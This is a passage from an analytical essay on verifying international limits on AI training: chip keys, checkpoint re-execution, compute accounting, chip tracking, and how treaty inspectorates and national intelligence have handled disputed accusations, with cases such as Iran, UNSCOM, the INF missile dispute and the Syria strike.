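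Baker and colleagues worry mainly about a chip company that colludes with the host, but an innocent host could worry that the company would help its accuser. If a Chinese data centre runs on Nvidia's H200s, any evidence from the chips against China would come from devices made by an American company. China could say that the company kept a copy of the keys, just as the Soviet Union could have objected to a seismometer key loaded by American engineers. The two sides could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare them with the published design. That would check for a back door, but it couldn't show that nobody had copied a key. For that, the host would need to see how the keys were made.

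The gateway tap protects an innocent host better, since the host has its own copy of everything the monitor received. But if State A and State B later give an arbiter different lists of hashes for the same day, the lists alone don't show which side changed its copy. The arbiter would need to have received the hashes as the device produced them, or to obtain copies that both sides signed at the time. The host must also be able to produce the data behind any hash for as long as the agreement requires, so a failed storage drive could look like concealment.

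With the current probe, the host's main protection is a cautious interpretation of the alarm. Kimpson stresses that an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm went off almost continuously during non-AI work, and it flagged runs that performed all the steps of training but discarded the results. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A monitor would therefore be misusing an alarm if it published it as proof of illegal training. If the monitor also owned the only probe, the host couldn't check whether the reading was real, though a duplicate sensor would help.

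None of the three layers protects a host against planted activity, such as a forbidden run that State A's front company starts on State B's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably detect. State B could then cite a prompt report as evidence of its innocence, but only if it noticed the run before State A announced it.

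### Repeating a sample of the run

A genuine record can still describe the work falsely. A host might admit that its chips were busy for seven weeks but claim they were training a harmless weather model. Partial re-execution tests this claim by repeating some of the work.

During the run, the host regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, along with the code and data that led from each checkpoint to the next. It gives the monitor a hash of each item. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the model, but they commit the host to one version of the record. The monitor chooses random segments of the run only after it has the hashes. For each segment, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

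The host won't hand its code and model to a rival, so the repetition runs on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The monitor supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust that the test is real. The host guards the room, perhaps shielding it against radio signals, and checks that nothing leaves except the agreed result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

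Suppose the host divides a seven-week run into 10,000 segments of about seven minutes each. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the monitor samples *k* segments, each sample misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Share of segments that is false | 20 sampled | 60 sampled | 300 sampled |
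| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 99% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* samples, and this number hardly depends on the length of the run. Sampling 300 segments means repeating 3% of this run. If the host had saved checkpoints ten times as often, the same 300 samples would mean repeating only 0.3%. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to network records and find that 3,200 random challenges would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

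These odds assume that false segments fail the test and that there are enough of them for a sample to find one, but either assumption could be wrong. A host could join records from several real runs, so that only the joins are false. With one false join among 10,000 segments, 300 samples would have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running checks that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model, as well as repeating a few segments, which takes much more compute.

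The host might also construct a record that the monitor can reproduce perfectly but that doesn't describe what the host did. Proposed defences include making the host use verifiably random starting settings and data order. The monitor can also test whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data it supposedly saw most recently. By 2025, researchers had tested these defences only in limited experiments, and the random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way.

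Sampling many segments can also produce a mismatch when the host is innocent. If an honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing to repeat, a monitor that samples 300 segments has a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch (bottom row of the table). Honest segments can fail to repeat because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The monitor can allow for small differences, but a wide tolerance lets a cheat hide larger ones.

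Engineers have made progress on this problem, at least for inference (running a finished model). Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of queries are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. But the monitor may need the same type of chip as the host, and may suspect that a Chinese-made chip contains a back door. Imitating the chip in software avoids that risk but could take about 10,000 times as much computation, according to one of the RAND interviewees.

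When a mismatch appears, it matters who repeats the test. A trusted cluster protects the host's secrets by releasing very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". If State A operates the cluster, nobody else can examine a "fail", and other states must again rely on State A's word. The original hashes let an arbiter confirm that it has received exactly the same segment and repeat it on its own machines. State B would have to expose its code to a second facility, but if it is innocent, it might well prefer that to being found in breach.

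### Adding up the chip-hours

Even if every declared segment is true, the host may have done something else in the remaining time. Compute accounting compares the declared work with everything the chips could have done. Under the simplest method in the RAND paper, the monitor counts how many hours the chips were active, perhaps with electricity meters, and then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

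*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, run for 1,000 hours, giving 10 million chip-hours. The host declares a run of 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and re-execution supports the claim. At 40% utilisation, this run accounts for all 10 million chip-hours. At 50%, it accounts for only 8 million, and the other 2 million would be enough for a hidden run a quarter of the size of the declared one.

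An error of ten percentage points in the assumed utilisation can therefore change the monitor's conclusion. A monitor that assumes 50% will raise a false alarm if an honest host managed only 40%, and one that assumes 40% will miss a hidden run if a skilled cheat reached 50%. Such an error is quite possible because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering. The range is narrower for large training runs, where developers commonly reach about 50%.

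Baker and colleagues would have the monitor assume high utilisation, which protects against concealment but is unfair to honest hosts that use their chips inefficiently. To reduce the unfairness, they suggest assuming a level that is achievable in practice and helping the host reach it. That help would transfer technology to a rival, although they think the gains would be small. The host may also have a good reason for lower utilisation, since a service that answers users quickly often uses its chips less efficiently.

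The monitor could instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips consumed by the operations they perform per unit of energy. But that efficiency changes with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's age. Meta, for instance, noticed that the speed of one of its training runs varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A third method checks whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work, much as Kimpson's probe does. It might catch a host that has found a more efficient way to run its chips without disclosing it, because running them differently could change the pattern.

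With all these methods, some share of the chip-hours will stay unexplained. How large a share is acceptable depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires. Baker and colleagues expect that amount to fall as algorithms improve, while the total supply of computing power grows. An unexplained 5% that seemed harmless when the agreement began could later be enough for a serious breach.

### Sites that keep no records

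Signed logs, taps and meters cover only the data centres where someone has installed them. State A alleges that the training run took place in a building that State B had registered as a warehouse. Even complete and accurate records from State B's declared sites would not show whether it did.

Signatures could make this case harder to prove. A host that builds a secret cluster would presumably disable the software that signs logs. If the engineer then brought out a genuine log, it would have no valid signature, just like a forgery. An arbiter who accepted only signed records would reject State A's fabrications, but also real evidence of the most serious kind of breach.

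The main technical answer is to track the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because a host can spread one training run across many small sites and partly because few companies can make advanced chips. Monitors could enter chips in a registry as they leave the factory and later check the location of a random sample. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 alone, and analysts expected it to ship up to two million in 2024. If State B can't account for 5,000 chips, the registry shows that they are missing, but not whether they are in a secret cluster, in a smuggler's hands or in a badly kept storeroom.

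Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without regular permission, so a stolen or hidden chip would eventually become useless. But this would also let whoever grants the permission switch off a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues thought states determined to cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and they found that most of the open problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The 2026 studies have begun this work with an untested gateway design and a trial on one chip. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of development, but were more hopeful about physical access, which can often substitute for missing technology. If the host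 let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

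## The case for an international inspectorate that checks accusations

Inspectors could count the chips in State B's warehouse, but they can't visit every large building in a country, so someone has to suggest where to look. The best-informed source is often a rival. Supporters of an international inspectorate, a body with its own staff that checks compliance, would let State A's accusation start an inquiry but not decide its outcome. The chip log, the thermal image and the engineer's account would help the inspectors choose a building, and they would base any finding on what they saw and measured there. If the accusation was false, State B would face an unwanted visit instead of sanctions.

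The former US arms control negotiator Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, suggested that states could more often use secret intelligence to point inspectors to a suspicious site without explaining how they learned of it. An unexplained tip is less credible than an explained one, but Ifft expected inspectors to learn over time whose tips to believe. That gives a state some reason not to send them on pointless trips. Ifft, who was writing after the failed search for Iraq's weapons, also thought that most of the world would trust a respected international body over any single country.

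Treaty negotiators also seem to have preferred international bodies for checking accusations. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. International bodies ran 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, in which one party suspects another of a breach. These figures describe what treaties provide for, so they can't show whether accused states accepted the results.

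Inspectors don't normally rule on whether a state has complied. Ifft explains that a team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a compliance judgement may need information from other sources. A council of member states usually makes that judgement, and its members have interests of their own. An inspectorate therefore makes the fact-finding more independent, but interested parties still decide whether the facts amount to a breach.

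### Who can stop an inspection

An inspection that finds nothing can still disrupt work and expose secrets, so a rival might make accusations just to get inside. Treaties deal with this by letting a council filter requests, and two major treaties set opposite defaults for whether a requested inspection goes ahead.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory. Preparations begin as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

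The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires at least 30 council members to vote for an inspection before it can start. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the council approves the inspection, inspectors arrive within six days of the request.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
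| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1997 | Agreed in 1996 but not in force |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |
| Votes needed | Three-quarters of all members to stop it | At least 30 members to approve it |
| Do the accuser and the accused vote? | No | No, but both may join the discussion |
| Information that can support a request | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Data from the treaty's sensors, a state's own technical means, or both |
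| Possible penalty for abuse | Paying some of the inspection's costs | Paying for preparations, or temporarily losing the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

Suppose that 20 council members support State A's request for an inspection, 12 oppose it and the rest abstain. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because 31 of that council's 41 members must vote against an inspection to stop it. The test-ban council would have 51 members, and 20 votes in favour would be too few to start an inspection. Abstentions therefore help the accuser under the first rule and the accused under the second. This matters if State B is a major trading partner, because many governments would rather abstain than take sides.

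The test-ban rule blocks more unfounded accusations than the chemical weapons rule does, but it also blocks more justified ones. Once a test-ban inspection has begun, however, it is hard to stop. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection may then continue unless a majority of all council members votes to end it.

The treaties also differ on what intelligence an accuser may use. A test-ban request can use technical information from a state's own satellites or sensors if the state obtained it consistently with international law. The article-by-article analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* adds that this includes respect for the sovereignty of states. A similar rule for AI would let State A rely on its thermal image but not on the engineer's testimony alone, and a log she smuggled out would be doubtful. The chemical weapons rule is broader and might admit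 all three. For a hidden training run, the narrower rule could exclude the only evidence of what the computation was for.

### The disputed documents on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, spent a decade examining an accusation of this kind. In 2005 it learned of documents, supplied by a member state, suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead. The documents came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran in 2004, according to Militarist Monitor's *Iran's Nuclear Aberration*. The IAEA (2011) described more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They covered a way of processing uranium known as "green salt", tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile to carry a new payload.

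The IAEA showed Iran material on all three projects at meetings in April and May 2008 (IAEA, 2008). Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged and the data fabricated, mainly citing faults in their form and format. The partial confirmation is weak evidence for either side, since a competent forger would also use real names.

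In 2003 the IAEA exposed forged documents about uranium from Niger by comparing them with genuine correspondence. It was harder to check the intelligence on Iran's alleged bomb studies this way. Iran's envoy complained that the United States had not handed over any originals and claimed that it had none, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

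Gareth Porter, an American journalist, listed eight signs that someone had fabricated the documents. *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (IPS, 2010) made a related argument. The missile drawings, dated March and April 2003, showed a warhead shape that the missile expert Mike Elleman thought Iran had started replacing by 2002 at the latest. IPS also reported that Iran had given the agency evidence that an outsider had forged the handwritten notes on a letter, which were the letter's only connection to green salt. Porter wrote for IPS, so these reports aren't independent of his case. The old warhead shape might mean that a forger had outdated information or that the project's engineers were using old drawings.

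The agency questioned the supplying state about its forensic tests and its underlying sources. It also gathered information from more than ten other member states and through its own work. By November 2011 it judged the information to be "overall, credible", because it came from many independent sources and was consistent about the technical details, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. This judgement covered the information as a whole and did not certify each document. Interviews with foreigners who had helped Iran supported some of the information. Sanger and Broad (2011) reported that the inspectors included a section on credibility because they knew readers would compare their findings with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

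Several governments can repeat the same informant, so the agency was right to ask where the documents had come from.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in July 2015 to resolve the remaining questions by the end of the year. The table gives some results from the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

| Subject | What the agency could support with other evidence | What remained open |
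| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisational structures | Iran denied that they formed a weapons programme |
| New missile payload | Two workshops existed and matched their descriptions in the documents | What the workshops had made |
| Detonators | Iran had developed a fast-acting type with features relevant to a nuclear device | Its purpose, since such detonators also have civilian and conventional military uses |
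| Explosives chamber at the Parchin military site | Satellite images supported the presence of a large cylinder in 2000 | What the cylinder was for and where it had gone |
| Preparing a nuclear test, and arming and firing the warhead | Nothing new after 2011 | Whether Iran had done the work at all |

The Parchin case shows that inspectors can gather evidence about an accusation, but that a host can limit what they find. The agency asked for access to one location at the site in February 2012. Satellite images then appeared to show a shroud over the main building, changes to its walls and roof, the demolition of five other structures and the scraping of soil over a wide area. The agency's director visited the building in September 2015, 43 months after the first request, and saw no explosives chamber.

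Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. But samples from the site contained no trace of explosives or the chemicals used to make them, though the agency would have expected to find traces after long-term storage. The samples did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. When Iran challenged the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph of its own, the agency obtained new images from different sources, which again supported the presence of the cylinder. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building and that the work at the site had "seriously undermined" verification, but it did not treat that work as proof of a weapons test.

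The agency also revised some suspicions in Iran's favour. In 2011 it measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at a laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms the operator declared. After re-evaluating the records in 2014, it judged that the amount involved was within the uncertainty of such measurements and accounts. It also decided that one sign of work on a neutron source, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb, was weaker than it had thought. A rival state would have had less reason to make these corrections, so they are some evidence that the inspectorate was not just repeating its suppliers' case.

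The agency concluded in its final assessment that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and some afterwards. These activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency found no credible indications that such work took place after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to any of it. It still called the disputed papers the "alleged studies documentation" and did not rule on whether they were genuine.

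Porter objected that the agency had in effect asked Iran to prove a negative, when the United States should have had to prove the documents authentic. His objection is strongest for the last row of the table, where the agency had nothing new to support the allegations. It is weaker for Parchin, where Iran made a specific claim about a building and the samples didn't support it.

*IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work* (Davenport, 2016) reported that the agency's governing board closed the investigation in December 2015. Politics helped to end it. According to the Associated Press's *Iran disputes UN finding that it worked on nuclear arms* (2016), Iran rejected the finding, but it and other countries were eager to move on so that a new nuclear deal could take effect. Some questions may therefore never be answered. The inquiry took ten years, which would be far too slow for a training run that lasts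 seven weeks.

### Inspection rules in a draft AI treaty

MIRI's draft treaty for AI is designed to work much faster. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to limit and monitor dangerous AI development. The inspection rules are in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, on a website that accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. They work as follows:

- The agency's executive council may propose an inspection of a suspected site when it has "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. It can act on a state's request or on its own staff's analysis.
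- A majority of the council must approve.
- The host must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- The inspectors work for the agency, but both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection must approve them.
- No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

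Under Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the council has 15 members with one vote each. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, but none of them has a veto. The accused state therefore can't block an inspection alone. Starting an inspection takes a simple majority of the council, or eight of 15 votes, a slightly lower share than the 30 of 51 required by the test-ban treaty.

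Unlike the chemical weapons and test-ban rules, neither article prevents the accuser or the accused from voting. If State A and State B are both on the council, their votes cancel out and the other 13 members decide. But if only State A is on the council, it helps decide whether its own accusation deserves an inspection.

A day's notice would probably be enough to delete files, but moving thousands of chips past people watching the exits would be hard. So the 24-hour limit is better suited to finding a secret cluster than to learning what it did. The rule on approving inspectors could also cause delay if State B rejected every name. The draft tries to avoid this by having the agency keep lists of inspectors that states have already approved.

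The annual limit on inspections protects a host from harassment, but it also restricts a search. Suppose State A has found 100 suspicious buildings, one of which contains the secret cluster. If nothing else distinguishes them, 20 inspections have a 20% chance of including the right one. Good intelligence is therefore still essential, and much of it will come from interested parties.

### When no state will accuse

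An inspectorate that acts only on complaints can do nothing if nobody complains. In the first two decades of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states don't request one against a violator backed by a great power.

Syria, which had Russia's support, is one possible example. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead. Russia alone could not have stopped one under the three-quarters rule, so that rule does not explain why the United States and its allies never requested one.

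The June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, published by Uppsala University, would allow inspections without an accusation from a state. A new AI treaty organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data volunteered by companies. An unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and the most important facilities would still receive routine visits.

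With an automatic trigger, a small country would not have to accuse a powerful one, and the accused would have less reason to call the inspection a political attack. But the data would still come from interested parties. State B might control its own grid operator, and chip exporters might prefer not to draw attention to a good customer. MIRI's draft also allows an inspection without an accuser, but only after a council vote, which leaves the decision with governments.

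Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. If a country had 1,000 large industrial sites and each produced one false alarm every ten years, there would be 100 false alarms a year, five times MIRI's limit on inspections. Someone would have to choose which alarms to investigate, and states could then put pressure on that person instead. A trigger also wouldn't stop a permanent member of the Security Council from protecting an ally after the inspection by vetoing UN sanctions, however clear the inspectors' findings.

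### Inspectors who spy

A host may also fear that the inspectors work for its rival. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation was partly true.

Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* in March 1999 that US intelligence services had used UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The commission had cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent their pictures to its inspectors. According to Gellman, the technicians who installed and maintained the system were American intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept military communications.

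The episode weakens the case for an inspectorate because it gives guilty hosts an excuse to refuse access and innocent hosts a reason to worry that inspectors will spy for the governments that lent them. UNSCOM's successor tried to reduce this risk by employing its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

An AI inspectorate might struggle to copy that reform. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international weapons inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. If the inspectorate couldn't hire enough experts, it might have to borrow them from AI companies or governments, which have a stake in the findings.

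MIRI's rule that both sides approve the inspectors would help a host keep out a known intelligence officer. But the host would also need to check the inspectors' equipment, as with Simmons's seismometer, because the UNSCOM antennas were in the relay stations.

### Access that reveals too much

Honest inspectors with clean equipment would still see things that the host wanted to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman centred their explanation on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argued that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that its own security suffers. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and two states may then be unable to make an agreement even though both would prefer one to an arms race. Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War were one of their cases.

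The same trade-off gives innocent hosts a reason to turn inspectors away, so a refusal is ambiguous evidence. The trade-off can also restrain the accuser. The handbook by UNIDIR and VERTIC notes that a state that wants intrusive access to others usually has to accept the same at home, so State A may hesitate to demand access it would refuse to give.

Both older treaties let a host limit access without refusing an inspection. Under the test-ban rules, a host may protect sensitive information unrelated to the inspection, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The inspectors' report then describes how much access the host gave and what alternatives it offered. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar provisions. In an AI case, State B might let inspectors count chips and measure power but not see its code.

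A state's refusal can be stronger evidence of guilt when inspectors ask for less access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an arbiter initially thinks there is a 20% chance that State B is guilty. Guilty states refuse full access 90% of the time, and innocent states with secrets to protect refuse it 60% of the time. If State B refuses full access, the probability of guilt rises only to about 27%. If the inspectors instead ask only to count chips, and 80% of guilty states but 10% of innocent ones refuse, a refusal raises the probability to about 67%.

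When a host agrees to a narrow inspection, inspectors learn less than they would from a broader one. If they counted 5,000 chips in a building that State B had called a warehouse, they would know that State B had misdescribed it, but they would need other evidence to learn whether the chips had been used to train a model or to answer customers' queries.

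## The case for states judging by their own intelligence

If State A's own satellites had convinced its government that State B was training a forbidden model, it would probably start preparing a response before inspectors had finished counting chips, whatever an international council decided. If the satellites had convinced it that State B was complying, a third country would struggle to persuade it otherwise with a forged log. On this view, governments rely on their own intelligence when they think their survival is at stake, so an agreement should protect that intelligence instead of trying to replace it.

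Relying on its own intelligence protects a state from other people's fabrications, but only partly. A state that operates its own satellite knows who has handled the pictures, but it knows much less about a document that an ally's agent bought from a stranger. The intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war included forgeries. The protection also goes mainly to the state that collected the evidence, because an arbiter who receives that evidence still has to trust the state that supplied it.

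### What treaties protect

Arms control treaties call a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical collection "national technical means", a phrase that first appeared in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the 1980s, noted that no treaty using the phrase had defined it. The United States did not want to discuss its more sensitive systems with the Soviet Union, and an incomplete list might have left any systems it omitted unprotected. American negotiators thought that the Soviet Union did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries.

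Treaties usually protect this kind of intelligence gathering with two promises. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to use concealment that impeded verification by them. Both promises applied only to collection that was consistent with international law. For up to three years, each side could also name one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles, up to six times a year. The other side then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and display the missiles in the open, where satellites could see them.

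Spy satellites became acceptable without any formal agreement. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first objected to spy satellites too, but dropped the objection in 1963, probably because it wanted to use them itself. US officials made this easier by not publicly admitting until 1978 that they photographed Soviet territory from space. By then secrecy had become a habit, which SIPRI blamed for President Carter's failure to release satellite photographs in support of a new arms treaty.

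Missiles on test flights transmit telemetry, radio measurements that engineers on the ground use to judge performance. A foreign listener can use it to work out how much a missile can carry, which the 1979 SALT II treaty limited, and to estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification, but they set no clear test for when it did. In 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that understanding.

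A similar clause for AI would suit State A's thermal image fairly well, since State B would break it by disguising the heat from a hidden cluster. Hacking into a laboratory's messages would be much harder to defend as lawful collection, and a limit on encryption would conflict with data centres' need to encrypt traffic to protect their customers.

Satellite pictures may also reveal less about AI than about missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount that a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts developed equipment that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. They argue that no comparable physical measurement would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. The older protections are also disappearing. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads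 and protected national technical means, expired in February 2026.

### The cost of showing the evidence

The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could pick up. A state that publishes an intercepted signal risks revealing to its target what it can intercept. But if it keeps the signal secret, it has to ask other states to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

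The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. In an article of that name (2019) and a book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they argue that an international body can ease the dilemma by protecting the secrets states share with it. The accusing state shows its intelligence to the body. The staff compare it with their own information and act on it, perhaps by requesting access to a site, but don't publish it or pass it to the accused state.

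In February 1993, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting. Persuaded by the images, the board backed a demand for access, but North Korea did not let the inspectors in and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence given to the agency and examined cases of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing follows from their theory, but the drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality alone, because other influences on nuclear programmes were changing too.

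International bodies have little choice but to accept such help. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which have spent decades building abilities it lacks. They also think authorising an international body to spy would expose states to new risks, whereas states already spy on each other.

Confidential sharing disadvantages the accused state. Carnegie and Carson warn that it gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence, since they choose which secrets to share. Secrecy makes selective disclosure harder to catch, because State B can't point out what is missing from a file it has never seen.

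### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States began to suspect Russia of a breach later that decade, it had to rely on intelligence. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) describes what followed.

The suspected missile, the 9M729, was a cruise missile. The treaty allowed test launches of some cruise missiles from fixed launchers on land, provided they were not meant for ground-based use. In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Neither test would have looked like a clear breach by itself, so the United States had to know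 that both involved the same missile to make its case.

| Date | What the United States disclosed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2013 | Concerns about compliance, raised privately with Russia | Russia denied any violation |
| January 2014 | The same concerns, raised with NATO allies | In September, NATO urged Russia to preserve the treaty |
| July 2014 | A public accusation that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile | Russia called the accusation "unsupported" |
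| March 2017 | A general's statement to Congress that Russia had deployed the missile | Russia continued to deny that it existed |
| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name | Russia admitted that it existed but said its range was legal |
| November 2018 | How Russia had disguised the tests | NATO foreign ministers declared a breach on 4 December |

Naming the missile revealed little about American sources, but it made Russia drop one of its denials. After that, the dispute was about range. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so a series of short flights could not show that the missile complied. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers what it said was the missile's launch canister and claimed a range of 480 kilometres, which the officers could not check by looking at a canister.

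NATO did not find a breach until almost five years after its first briefing. As late as July 2018, its leaders said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment", given that Russia had offered no credible answer. Their eventual agreement was important politically, but many allies depended on American intelligence, so it did not amount to 29 independent confirmations. The Dutch government was an exception, telling its parliament in November 2018 that it could confirm the missile's development independently.

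On 20 October 2018, more than six weeks before NATO declared a breach, President Trump announced that he intended to withdraw the United States from the treaty. The British government did not know beforehand what he would say. The House of Commons Defence Committee considered the withdrawal justified and rejected claims that the United States had wanted an excuse to deploy missiles in Asia. The committee had an interest too, because Britain was within range of Russian missiles and belonged to the alliance making the accusation. Still, the public record shows that Russia changed its story about whether the missile existed, and readers can give that some weight without having seen the secret evidence on its range.

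### The building Israel bombed in Syria

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor that Israel believed contained a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Israel had not tried to persuade an international body first, and it did not publicly admit the attack until 2018.

Israel had shared its evidence with Washington before the strike. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, George W. Bush recalled that American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He therefore refused Israel's request that the United States bomb it. The two governments largely agreed about the building but not about how much certainty an attack required.

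The United States gave its information to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the public in April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for attacking before inspectors could investigate, and criticised the delay in sharing the intelligence.

Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said that the destroyed building had been a non-nuclear military facility and that the uranium had come from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, but Syria didn't let the inspectors return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the UN Security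 Council, which imposed no penalty. In September 2025 the agency reported finding processed uranium at another Syrian site, which it was examining for links to the building.

The case is good evidence that a state's own intelligence can find something inspectors have missed. But the bombing destroyed much of what inspectors would have needed to check Israel's claim, and it gave Syria an alternative explanation for the uranium. If Israel had been wrong, the bombing would also have made that harder for Syria to prove. If State A bombed the warehouse in State B, it would likewise destroy the chips and storage drives that could show what had been running there.

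### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

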